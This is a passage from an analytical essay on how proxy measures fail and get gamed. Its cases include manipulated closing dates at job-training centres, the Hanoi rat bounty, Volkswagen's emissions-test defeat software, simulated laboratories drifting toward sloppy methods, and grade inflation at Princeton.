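and lose it the award, so it does better to carry them over into the next year. A centre at 75% could close all ten and still be at 71%. A centre at 50% has already lost its award. Both of these do best to close the cases immediately and start the new year without them.

Centres typically closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when the centres were doing either very well or very badly against their targets. It is hard to see why a centre's performance against its target should affect when a trainee is ready to leave.

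The centres that manipulated their dates the most also had the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Courty and Marschke infer that manipulating the dates took resources away from training. Weak centres may also have had more reason to manipulate their dates, in which case the poor results could have come first.

In 1990 the Department phased out the termination measures. Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had suggested that these measures led centres to concentrate on quick job placement with no lasting effect on skills. The new measures covered employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. The Department also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee, which had discouraged longer training.

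Centres adapted again. In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed centres by telephone, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant question said that case managers had started to follow trainees until the three months were over. All contact stopped after the third month. One centre called in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, a second offered childcare, transport and clothing allowances, and a third urged employers to be patient.

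Some of this was real help, since someone who keeps a job for 13 weeks thanks to free childcare may well keep it for longer. The sudden stop suggests that the measure determined how long the help lasted, but it would be hard to say when helping someone stay in work turned into manipulation.

Courty and Marschke propose measuring employment on a random day within a long window, so that centres could not prepare for the date. This makes inside knowledge of the measure less valuable, as random replacement does in the model of learning by shirking.

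The next redesign came in 2000, when the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced the 1982 programme. It extended the follow-up period to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also compared trainees' earnings before and after training, which may have reduced the incentive to admit people who would do well anyway ("cream-skimming").

The comparison introduced a new statistical error. People's earnings tend to dip just before they enter training, so on average they would recover somewhat even if the training were useless. An honest flaw like this belongs at the start of the staged sequence, but here it appeared after almost two decades of gaming. The gaming also continued. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) report in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that in 2002 congressional auditors found that the need to meet targets might be the main factor in deciding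 who received services.

### Was there an honest first phase?

The later part of the staged claim fits this programme well, since centres gamed the measure, officials redesigned it and centres adapted. Courty and Marschke acknowledge that politics, lobbying or chance could also have caused the rule changes. They say they found no evidence of this in the changes they examined, though they mention that companies selling classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure.

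There is much less evidence for the early part of this path. The first recorded behaviour is centres keeping failed cases open, before any money was at stake. Some of those cases may have stayed open through neglect, so this is not certain evidence of gaming. But Courty and Marschke describe no earlier period in which centres simply did their work and the measure slipped. Critics also expected cream-skimming from the outset, and it was one reason for early opposition to the measures.

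The measure was certainly imperfect. Heckman and colleagues write that the value such programmes add does not necessarily correlate strongly with short-term outcomes like having a job. So there was probably slippage in the early years, but nothing indicates that it ever occurred without manipulation.

Courty and Marschke give a hypothetical example of a measure that works until someone rewards it. They imagine designers who check beforehand and find that centres with high employment rates also raise earnings the most. Once the rates carry a reward, gaming becomes the easiest way to raise them, and the centres with the highest rates might produce the smallest gains. They use the example to argue that designers can find out how easy a measure is to game only by trying it. It is a good argument, but it assumes that an honest phase comes first.

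Other organisations may have had a period when a measure worked before people manipulated it. Li and colleagues cite General Electric, where managers rated one another. For the first few years the ratings helped to separate competent managers from incompetent ones, but then employees learned to arrange their feedback so that everyone got a good rating. The account comes from a book co-written by Jack Welch, the chief executive at the time, so it is his recollection and not a measurement of how well the ratings worked.

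### Testing whether rewards weaken the link

A more systematic approach is to compare how closely a measure tracks the goal before and after someone starts to reward it. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, proposed that if the correlation falls once the measure is in use, agents are gaming it. They found evidence for this in data from a public-sector organisation.

Courty and Marschke made a more cautious claim in the version published in 2008, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, where they reported evidence "consistent with the existence of distortions". Distortion is a wider term than gaming because it also covers productive effort that goes to the wrong tasks. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, say the data came from the job-training programme and describe the support it gave as weak.

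Sloof and van Praag then applied the test to companies that had begun to base executives' bonuses on "economic value added", which is roughly a company's operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. Most made the change in the mid-1990s. In 34 of these companies, the average correlation between yearly changes in this measure and shareholder returns fell from 0.295 in the eight years before adoption to 0.070 in the eight years after. In 34 companies of similar size in the same industries that did not adopt it, the correlation rose from 0.012 to 0.104.

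Some of the drop was slippage that came from how boards chose the measure. A board is more likely to adopt a measure that has recently tracked the company's value well, and in some companies that recent record will have been partly luck. The correlation then falls even if no executive does anything differently. Head office made the same kind of mistake when it rewarded a depot for forty lucky ratings.

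To allow for this, Sloof and van Praag also matched adopters with companies that had shown almost the same correlation beforehand. The adopters' correlation fell by 0.226 and the other companies' fell by 0.062, which suggests that luck accounted for a little over a quarter of the adopters' drop. Over ten-year periods, the falls were 0.211 and 0.119, so luck would account for more than half, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

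They also tested for gaming, using the covariance between the measure and shareholder returns. If incentives have not become weaker overall, a fall in this covariance suggests gaming. The adopters' covariance did fall relative to that of the comparison companies, but mostly because the comparison companies' covariance rose, while the adopters' own fell only slightly. The evidence for gaming is therefore weaker than the evidence for distortion in general.

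None of these tests can establish a path, because each averages over the whole period after the reward begins. The result could be the same whether the correlation declined slowly as executives learned or collapsed in the first month.

### The Hanoi rat bounty, month by month

Events in the rat bounty of 1902 can be dated much more precisely. The main authority is the historian Michael Vann, who wrote an article about the bounty in 2003 and a book in 2018. Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* describes the book as a mixture of scholarship and graphic novel. The records are incomplete, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, so some details are uncertain.

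Everything Everywhere's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre of 1902* reports that hired catchers killed 7,985 rats in the last week of April under the first scheme, which paid for corpses. In May they killed over 4,000 a day and in June over 10,000, with a peak of 20,112 on 21 June. Yet John and colleagues note that the rat population underground seemed unaffected. The city was counting dead rats, which was a poor measure of how many were left.

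For about two months, the payments sharply increased the number of corpses without noticeably lowering the number of rats, and no account mentions cheating. This honest first phase fits causal failure better than slippage, because raising the proxy did not bring the goal closer.

The French then switched the bounty to tails and opened it to everyone. According to Saigoneer, the tails at first came from rats that people had killed, and the tailless rats appeared later. An investigation found that people were also bringing rats into Hanoi from elsewhere, and that some of the breeding took place in the countryside outside the city. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann calls it a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful", which implies that people knew what they were doing.

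Hanoi therefore went from an honest failure to manipulation within months, and it supports the staged claim better than the job-training programme does. But the redesign came before the manipulation and made it easier. Breeding rats could have paid under the old scheme too, but once catchers could hand in a tail instead of a corpse, they could be paid for a rat and still leave it alive to produce more.

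The agents also changed, from hired catchers to the general public. No account describes the catchers gradually learning to cheat under the corpse scheme. Officials gave a new group a measure that was easier to exploit, and some of them soon exploited it. If the corpse scheme and the tail scheme count as separate cases, the first was an honest failure throughout. Only the second could have changed from honest to manipulated, in the short time before people began letting tailless rats go.

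## Were emissions defeat devices adversarial from the start?

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers designed software to cheat the emissions test for its American diesel cars, and the first cars to contain it were 2009 models. On that evidence, the failure was manipulation from the start, unlike in Hanoi, where hired catchers delivered rats honestly for about two months before officials changed the bounty and other people began to exploit it. But the engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, and American regulators had been objecting to similar devices since the 1970s, so the answer depends on how far back we trace the case.

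### How a laboratory test stands in for the road

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants less NOx in the air but can't measure every car on the road, so it relies on a laboratory test. The manufacturer puts a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car runs through a published schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The manufacturer can't sell the model without an EPA certificate, which depends on these results. The EPA is the regulator, cleaner air is the goal, the laboratory result is the proxy and the manufacturer is the agent.

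Every car follows the same driving schedule in an emissions test. This makes the results comparable, but the schedule covers only some of the conditions drivers meet. A car may emit more NOx on a steep hill or a cold morning than on the test rollers, even if nobody designed it with the test in mind. A fixed schedule also makes it easy for a car's computer to detect that a test is under way.

Carmakers may adjust emission controls to suit conditions such as temperature or speed. Under American rules, any part of the design that senses such conditions and adjusts the controls is an "auxiliary emission control device", and the manufacturer must list and justify each one. According to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, from January 2017, one of these devices is legally a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers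 can reasonably expect in normal use. There are exceptions if the official test substantially covers those conditions, if the vehicle needs protection against damage or accident, or if the device does no more than starting the engine requires.

This definition does not require an intention to cheat the test. An engineer could mistakenly create a defeat device by weakening a control in cold weather out of needless worry about the engine. So the legal term alone does not establish manipulation.

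An English court took a narrower view in July 2026. Judge Sara Cockerill ruled that the term covers only devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the controls work differently when they sense the test, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën, and she rejected most of the main allegations. The claimants' lawyers, who were considering an appeal, said that courts elsewhere in Europe had interpreted the law more broadly. A control that weakens in the cold for no good reason, but was never meant to respond to the test, could therefore be a defeat device in the United States and not in England, even though it would add the same amount of NOx to the air in both places.

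### What the software did

According to the Statement of Facts that Volkswagen accepted as part of its plea, the company wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where much stricter NOx limits applied in full from the 2007 model year. Supervisors in engine development realised that they could not design a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough customers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the standard test schedules. The car met the limits during a test, then switched to another mode on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed.

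In a civil complaint against the company, the Maryland Attorney General explained why the engineers found the limits so hard to meet. The first of these engines had a trap that collected NOx, and had to run on a richer fuel mixture periodically to clean it. Cleaning the trap often enough, and recirculating enough exhaust gas, kept NOx within the limit but produced extra soot. The soot would have clogged and broken a separate filter within 50,000 miles, but the car had to meet the standard for at least 120,000. So the software cleaned the trap often during a test and much less often on the road.

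The cars could meet the limit for the short time that the test measured, but not for the years that the EPA cared about.

Audi's larger engines had a different problem. They sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to break down NOx, but the tank was too small to last the 10,000 miles between services. A bigger tank would have taken up boot space. Some competitors scheduled services every 5,000 or 7,500 miles, according to the Maryland complaint. Audi's software instead used less urea on the road, where these cars emitted roughly nine times the legal limit of NOx.

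In both designs the software improved the laboratory result without reducing emissions on the road, so the failure was causal in form, and an agent produced it. Some of the gap between test and road emissions might have existed without the software. Suppose a car without it would have emitted twice the limit on the road, an excess of 1 times the limit. A car that emits 35 times the limit has an excess of 34 times the limit, so the software would account for 33 of those 34, or 97%.

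### The NOx gap and the fuel gap

Fuel consumption also differs between the laboratory and the road, but that is a separate proxy failure, and the fuel gap can shrink while the NOx gap grows. Cleaning the NOx trap and the soot filter uses extra fuel, so a Volkswagen that cleaned them less on the road saved fuel there while emitting more NOx. Anyone who looked for cheating by comparing these cars' official fuel figures with drivers' receipts might have found an unusually close match.

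Across the European industry, the fuel gap grew gradually. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official figures for new cars with drivers' own records. On average, the cars used roughly 10% more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and about 40% more in the mid-2010s. Manufacturers had many legal ways to prepare a car for the test, so the gap could arise without a defeat device. Its slow growth looks more like the result of people learning which preparations improved the test figures than of a defeat device.

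Between 2000 and 2014, the European NOx limit for diesel cars fell from 0.5 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. The ICCT estimates that emissions on the road fell from about 1 gram per kilometre to about 0.6. Diesel cars therefore went from emitting twice the limit to more than seven times the limit, even though their emissions fell. Most of that change came from the stricter limit. But the permitted laboratory result fell by 84% and road emissions by only 40%, which suggests that much of the engineers' progress applied only to the test. These averages can't show how much of that progress came from legal tuning and how much from cheating.

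The American evidence on Volkswagen is much clearer. In May 2014 the ICCT published a study in which West Virginia University researchers tested three diesel vehicles on the road. Two, both Volkswagens with the 2.0-litre engine, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted level of NOx. The third, a BMW, emitted far less. One car is a small comparison group, but its result makes it hard to blame the Volkswagens' whole excess on an unrealistic test.

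### What Volkswagen's engineers knew

The best evidence of what the designers knew comes from 2006, before the scandal. On 17 May, an engineer emailed colleagues about the Audi software, which was already active in the data for the American engine. The engineer called it pure cycle-beating, meaning its only purpose was to detect and defeat the test, and wrote that in this form it could "absolutely not be used for US'07", the company's name for the American project.

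A supervisor authorised its use in development anyway. That autumn junior engineers objected, and the issue went up to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November, employees explained the software's purpose and design. The head of development approved it and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The team argued again in October 2007, and a new head of development let the project continue.

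Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue*, a chapter of its annual report for 2017, places the decision in late 2006, "below Board of Management level", and says that no member of that board knew about the software then or for many years afterwards. The Statement of Facts dates the agreement to deceive American regulators to about May 2006. The two dates are compatible, because engineers were already using the software in development before the November meeting approved it for production. On either date, people at Volkswagen knew the software's purpose well before the EPA certified any of these cars.

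The manipulation also developed after the cars went on sale. In 2012 some customers' cars broke down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road, which kept their emissions down for too long. To make test detection more accurate, the engineers set the cars to start in road mode and used steering wheel movement as an extra clue, since nobody steers during a dynamometer test. Some employees objected again, but a senior supervisor approved the change in about April 2013. Volkswagen later installed it in older cars too, through an update that it presented to customers as an improvement.

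After learning of the road study's results in 2014, managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate with regulators. Employees gave California's air regulator false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. In August 2015 one employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. The company admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made this public two weeks later. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 American vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. Worldwide, Volkswagen found noticeable discrepancies between test and road emissions in about eleven million vehicles, though it maintained that the software was unlawful only in the United States.

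### What the courts have settled

In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig settled part of the question of who knew when it convicted four former Volkswagen managers. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison over the sale of more than two million vehicles. Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, received two years and seven months for aggravated fraud. The other two received suspended sentences, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025).

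Hadler took charge in 2007, so his conviction does not by itself establish who approved the software in 2006. The verdict was not final when the court gave it, and the defendants saw themselves as scapegoats, according to a report on the German stock-market page *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*. The page also reported the presiding judge's complaint that some witnesses had deliberately given false or vague accounts, in part because they were involved. That is a good reason to trust the emails from 2006 more than anyone's later memories.

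It is still unclear how high in the company knowledge of the software went. The court suspended the separate trial of Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, because of ill health. The Maryland complaint alleges that in July 2006, when he ran Audi, he learned that small urea tanks might make it hard to meet the standards. Even if true, this would not show that he knew about the software. Another 31 people faced charges in four other proceedings at the time of the 2025 verdict. In November 2026, when a new attempt at a fraud trial was expected, Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* still described the question of responsibility as unresolved.

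This uncertainty matters less for classifying the failure than for deciding whom to punish. If the agent is the company, the failure was deliberate as long as the people who designed and approved the software knew its purpose. On Volkswagen's own account, one could also treat the board as a regulator and the engineers as its agents. The board wanted a diesel it could sell legally in America and took the certificates as evidence that it had one. The engineers obtained the certificates for a car that did not meet the legal requirements. On this reading, there was a second proxy failure within the first, and it was deliberate from the same date.

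### Audi's acoustic function

The software itself dates from before 2006. In 1999 Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, began work on a large diesel engine for European luxury cars. According to the Maryland Attorney General's complaint, Audi's engineers had found that injecting extra fuel on ignition could remove a diesel's clatter at start-up but pushed the engine over the European emissions limit in the laboratory. They then wrote software that recognised the European test and turned off the extra injection while the test ran. Audi called the software the "acoustic function" because the injection reduced noise.

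Only the extra injection was innocent, although the name suggests that the whole feature was and that somebody later misused it. The injection was meant to make the engine quieter. The software that switched it off during a test was written to get a car through a test it would otherwise have failed, and its designers almost certainly knew that.

Accounts differ on whether Audi ever sold cars with this function. Anonymous company sources told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that Audi never put it into production, according to Green Car Reports. But Fortune (2016) reported that New York State's lawyers alleged in July 2016 that Audi had used the software on diesels in Europe from 2004 to 2008, and that Volkswagen's engineers had adapted it for American cars in 2006. Maryland's complaint gives the same years and identifies the engine as the 3.0-litre V6.

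The states' version seems more likely to be right. It specifies an engine and a range of years, and Maryland's lawyers drew on company documents, testimony from current and former employees, and press reports. Handelsblatt's sources were anonymous and came from a company with an interest in a shorter history. But a complaint is one side's case. Volkswagen's guilty plea doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the Statement of Facts covers only American law and American cars, though it confirms that the engineers borrowed the concept from Audi.

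The disagreement affects when the manipulation started, but not whether an honest period came before it. If Audi sold the cars, it was cheating the European test from the first sale in about 2004. If it didn't, the function was an unused trick, and no proxy failure occurred until Volkswagen put a version of it on the road. Handelsblatt's sources also said that several engineers who had worked on the function later moved to Volkswagen's diesel programme. If so, Volkswagen learned the trick from them rather than by trial and error.

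The email of May 2006 leaves open the possibility of a brief period before anyone intended to cheat an American test. The function was "nearly always activated" in the American data at that point, but perhaps it had come along with borrowed code. Even if so, that period ended long before the cars went on sale. Code in a development file does not pollute the air or win a certificate, so the proxy failure had not yet begun during that period.

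### Earlier defeat devices

American regulators have tested the exhaust of new cars since the late 1960s, and the driving schedule at the core of the test dates from the 1972 model year. In one of the first disputes, in 1973, the EPA accused Volkswagen of failing to disclose switches that cut back pollution controls on some of its cars at certain temperatures. The company paid $120,000 to settle and admitted no wrongdoing.

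Temperature switches are much more ambiguous than software that recognises a test. A cold engine may run badly with its emission controls fully on, so an engineer could have an honest reason to install one. But the switch also helps a car to pass a test that always takes place in a warm room. Manufacturers still rely on this ambiguity, and argued in the English litigation that emission controls may legitimately work differently in some conditions and that their case was fundamentally unlike Volkswagen's. Cockerill made an adverse finding about a coolant-temperature device in some Mercedes cars, but also found that it did not make the emission controls less effective.

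In a larger case in 1998, seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, settled with the US government over about 1.3 million truck engines. The engines passed their laboratory test, which was separate from the one for cars. During steady motorway driving, their software changed the timing of the fuel injection, which again saved fuel but raised NOx. The makers paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, then a record for an environmental case, and did not admit to breaking the law.

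The trick was well known by 2006. The industry had a word for it, "cycle-beater", and the Volkswagen engineer who sent the warning could use the idea without explaining it. In the summer of 2015, Volkswagen's managers expected costs similar to those other companies had faced in earlier cases, partly because a law firm had advised them that American authorities had settled those cases amicably. But the managers were close to being caught by then, and the engineers did not necessarily expect the same in 2006.

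### Three possible starting points

"From the start" can refer to the start of the test, the start of the industry's attempts to exploit it, or the start of Volkswagen's device.

| What started | When | Adversarial at that point? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory test as a proxy for road emissions | Late 1960s to 1972 | Not necessarily, since a fixed test misses some driving conditions even if nobody exploits it |
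| The car industry's exploitation of the test | By 1973 | Yes, if the EPA was right about the switches, but the makers' intent is disputed |
| Volkswagen's American device | Designed in 2006, on sale as 2009 models | Yes, and deliberate |

The test was imperfect from the start, whether or not anyone exploited it. There may have been a period when nobody did, but it would have been short. Manufacturers knew the driving schedule and needed the certificate from the beginning, and the EPA brought its complaint against Volkswagen only a year or so after the 1972 schedule came in. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between test and road emissions at the time.

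### Counterexample or late stage?

The American diesels support a strong case against the view that failures usually move from honest slippage to manipulation. The cheating came before the first certificate. Engineers went ahead despite a written warning and objections from colleagues, so they did not drift into cheating through small, defensible choices whose effect on the test they understood only later. They also didn't need years of feedback to learn what raised the score, because the EPA published the test and Audi had already written the code. The stages that should come first are missing from the history of these cars, and what happened earlier at other companies doesn't change that.

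On the opposing view, the cars were one episode in a failure that had lasted more than thirty years. Regulators adopted an imperfect test, and manufacturers adjusted their engines to it, first with devices that were arguably justified, such as temperature switches, and later with software that responded to the pattern of driving. Regulators tightened the limits, which made honest compliance more expensive and cheating more attractive. By the time Volkswagen cheated, both the incentive and the technique existed. Regulators then redesigned their testing. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen in 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen vehicles for defeat devices, and from 2017 the European Union began to require tests on the road. Someone who saw only the period from 2006 to 2015 would miss all of this, just as someone who started watching the delivery depot in its third year would see only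 the fake reviews.

This longer history explains well why the cheating was so easy to start, but it combines different companies, vehicles, limits and tests. The Statement of Facts does not link Volkswagen's software to the truck engines of 1998 or the switches of 1973. The only documented predecessor of that software came from Audi, and it was written to recognise a test. The European fuel figures better support the idea of a gradual drift, because the gap widened over more than a decade, but they concern another proxy.

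The American diesels are therefore a counterexample to the claim that every proxy failure begins honestly. They are weaker evidence against the claim that most do, because they are a single case and because an industry that has already learned to cheat a test can produce many new failures that are manipulative from the start. For the same reason, counting each new model as a separate case would make manipulation from the start look more common than counting the whole history of the test as one case.

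## Which failures skip the path or never finish it?

The proxy failure in Volkswagen's American diesels skipped the honest stages. Some other failures become severe even though nobody ever learns to exploit the measure, and some stay mild for decades.

### Bad methods in honest laboratories

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats, to test whether rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish could still ruin research methods. Reliable knowledge is the goal, the number of published papers is the proxy, the laboratories are the agents, and the universities and funders that reward output are the regulator.

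Each laboratory has a level of effort from 1 to 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are. Rigour takes time, so in each round a laboratory starts a new study with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort).

Every laboratory begins with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8, where power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Effort also affects the chance of a false positive, which means finding an effect that does not exist:

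false positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort) = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05.

If one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones, a laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers as one with an effort of 75.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a round | 0.625 | 0.765 |
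| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a study gives a positive result | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Papers per round | 0.078 | 0.199 |
| Share of those papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

The careless laboratory makes slightly more true discoveries per round because it runs more studies, but more than two thirds of its papers are wrong, and readers can't tell which ones are wrong.

After each round, the program closes one laboratory and opens another. It draws ten at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and copies the one that has earned the most credit for its publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change, and no laboratory changes its own methods.

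Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose. They then tried to stop the decline with replications, studies that repeat published work. Effort still collapsed under very favourable conditions, in which journals published every replication and laboratories lost 100 times the credit they had earned for any finding that failed to replicate. When they forced half of all studies to be replications, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its lowest level.

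A simpler version of the simulation, without copying, helps explain this. With enough replication, careful laboratories scored higher on average than careless ones. But the highest scores still belonged to careless laboratories that had by luck escaped a failed replication, and the full simulation copies high scorers.

This is close to ordinary slippage, in which selecting on a score also selects for its error. The delivery depot's error did not build up because its luck lasted only a year, but in the simulation errors accumulate because new laboratories inherit the methods that produce them. Slippage can therefore become severe without turning into manipulation.

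The evidence that this has happened in real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this stayed flat over the period, although a much-cited paper had warned about the problem in 1962. The lack of improvement fits a system in which incentives outweigh good advice, but the simulation predicts a decline. The figures also don't show whether scientists cut corners on purpose or learned poor methods in good faith, and Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture.

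They also point out that a cheater may invent a trick that spreads because it brings success. If a student copies a successful supervisor's way of analysing data without knowing why it works so well, the failure starts as manipulation and continues as an honest habit, the reverse of the staged sequence.

In the follow-up *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) argue that some reforms could slow the decline sooner than changing the underlying incentives, which takes institutions a long time.

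### A hormone that began as a forgery

The hormone race between embryos and their mothers, which John and colleagues use as an example of the proxy treadmill, cannot involve intention. They took the case from McCoy and Haig's *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, which gives a fuller history.

Early pregnancy needs progesterone, a hormone made by a temporary gland in the mother's ovary. In most mammals, luteinizing hormone from the mother's pituitary keeps this gland working, so her body can end a pregnancy by withdrawing luteinizing hormone. Embryos of monkeys, apes and horses make their own version of it, chorionic gonadotropin, which keeps the gland working even if the mother's supply stops.

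McCoy and Haig conjecture that the embryo's hormone began as a faked signal of health, which kept the pregnancy going whatever the mother's body would otherwise have done. Mothers then evolved to require far more of the hormone. Only a reasonably healthy embryo could produce that much, so the hormone became a reliable signal of health.

The hormone's level became a less reliable sign of an embryo's health, because embryos evolved ways to raise it without being any healthier. Humans now have six copies of a key gene for the hormone in each set of chromosomes. The human embryo's version also lasts much longer in the blood than luteinizing hormone, with half of a dose disappearing in 11 to 462 hours rather than 21 to 25 minutes. In response, the level that mothers required rose again.

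On this account, the forgery came before the honest period. McCoy and Haig describe a similar order in the sea lamprey, a jawless fish whose larvae release a chemical that guides migrating adults. Males began producing the same chemical to attract females, and females then began using it to judge a male's size and condition. Males later evolved to make up to 8,000 times as much.

The inflation of the embryo's hormone is better established than any loss of information. Once every embryo has the extra gene copies, a higher threshold can separate strong embryos from weak ones as well as the old one did, just as a regulator can subtract 2 from every score if every agent has added 2. The early history is also an inference from modern genes and hormones.

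Keegan and Patten (2022), in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, offer another explanation. Suppose a stretch of DNA makes mothers produce less of the hormone and embryos produce more. A mother with one copy of it would tend to miscarry the embryos that did not inherit it, so the DNA could spread without benefiting mothers or embryos. The hormone would not need to indicate an embryo's quality, and if it didn't, there would be no proxy to fail. Keegan and Patten say that both explanations could be true. The laboratories, though only simulated, therefore show more clearly that a failure can grow without intent.

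### Princeton's grades

University grades are a proxy for how well students have mastered their subjects, and employers and graduate schools use them to choose between applicants. Princeton's share of A grades had been rising for decades when the faculty voted by a two-thirds majority in 2004 to restrain it, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Under the new guideline, A's should make up no more than 35% of each department's grades. The university never quite met that target, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Fresh Look at Grading* put the share in undergraduate courses at 41.8% in 2010–13.

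The faculty dropped the target in October 2014. The Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025* shows that 66.7% of course grades are now in the A range (A−, A or A+), up from 39.3% in 2005.

McCoy and Haig blame the retreat on competition. They compare Princeton to a female bird that stops caring about a popular ornament. Her sons may lack the ornament, and other females will then reject them. Similarly, a university that marks strictly when others don't may put its graduates at a disadvantage and lose applicants to its rivals.

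The university's own explanation is different. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) reports a committee's findings that the targets caused stress and that people too often mistook them for quotas. The committee found no measurable harm to graduates' chances of getting jobs or places on further courses, but it thought the targets worried potential applicants, so competition probably played some part through what applicants believed. The committee also found that grades had started to fall a year before the policy began, as staff became more aware of the issue, so the target itself may have caused only part of the fall.

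None of these accounts mentions anyone falsifying a grade. The university noticed inflation, redesigned its rules and then gave up, without the manipulation that is supposed to come first. Professors awarded the higher grades openly, and some deny that there is a failure. *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) quotes an economics professor who says that higher grades accurately reflect better work, because students have more resources than a decade ago. But a molecular biologist says that it has become harder for outstanding students to stand out.

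A proxy can inflate without losing information if every score rises by the same amount. Letter grades can't do this indefinitely because they have a ceiling. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*, gives figures for philosophy courses at Harvard, where the share of A's rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year. If someone picks two of these grades at random, the chance that both are A's has risen from

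0.30 × 0.30 = 9% to 0.66 × 0.66 = 44%.

In almost half of such pairs, the grades no longer help an employer choose. They may still identify weak students well, since low grades are now rarer. So this proxy is less informative than it was, but not useless.

Grade inflation has not led to widespread faking, perhaps because employers don't rely heavily on grades, which would limit what anyone could gain by faking one. Princeton's careers director told Cipriano that most employers look at the whole applicant.

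Competition can also stop a failure early. John and colleagues imagine a sales department that rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make, so the staff cut calls short and lose sales. Because the firm bears that loss, its managers have a good reason to fix the measure. If they don't, the firm may go bankrupt, which would also end its use of the measure. Competition tends to preserve inflated grades, however, because a university that inflates its grades passes much of the harm on to employers, while one that resists inflation on its own risks losing applicants.

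A university has less to fear from grading strictly if its rivals do too, and that may be starting to happen. The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026) reports that most of Princeton's peers are now acting against grade inflation. From autumn 2027, Harvard will cap A's in most undergraduate courses at 20% of students plus four. A's at Harvard had already fallen from 60% to 53% in a single term after instructors were asked to restrain their grading.

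### New measures for practised agents

Agents who have learned to game one measure may not have to start again when the regulator replaces it. In the American job-training programme, for example, local centres had apparently used closing dates to hide their failures before any money depended on their scores. When the 1982 act attached money to a similar measure, they did not need a period of honest work to learn that the closing date mattered.

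The records don't show whether centres manipulated the dates from the first day of the new scheme, but centres could easily have done so. The records are less helpful about the later switch to three-month follow-ups, because the survey that found centres adapting to it took place about four years after officials began to phase out the old measures. That was long enough for centres to learn a new method from scratch. Hanoi's switch from rat corpses to tails is a weaker example, because the bounty on tails was open to people who had never worked under the old one.

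Sometimes people can see from a measure's formula how to exploit it. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Scientists who already knew that citing their own papers raised their citation totals could do the same to raise the new index, and Smaldino and McElreath note that some have.

They also describe a more brazen method, in which a group of researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, cited their own work extensively in them and put them on a university server. When Google indexed the papers, the researchers' scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically. For example, a scientist with ten papers that have four citations each has an h-index of 4. Six fake papers that cite all ten would give each of them ten citations and raise the index to 10.

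The group wanted to expose a weakness, not win promotion. Their demonstration proves that someone can manipulate such a measure as soon as it exists, but it doesn't prove that people usually do.

### Why famous failures are a misleading sample

Counting how many well-known failures followed the staged sequence could give a badly wrong answer, even if every case history were accurate.

Consider an invented example. Organisations adopt 100 proxies. Of these, 60 never get beyond slippage, 30 pass through the stages and end in manipulation, and agents manipulate the other 10 at once. Suppose that the public hears only about manipulation, since slippage rarely produces a scandal or a court case. Then 40 cases become known, and the share of them that followed the sequence is

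30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.

Among all the proxies, the share is only 30%.

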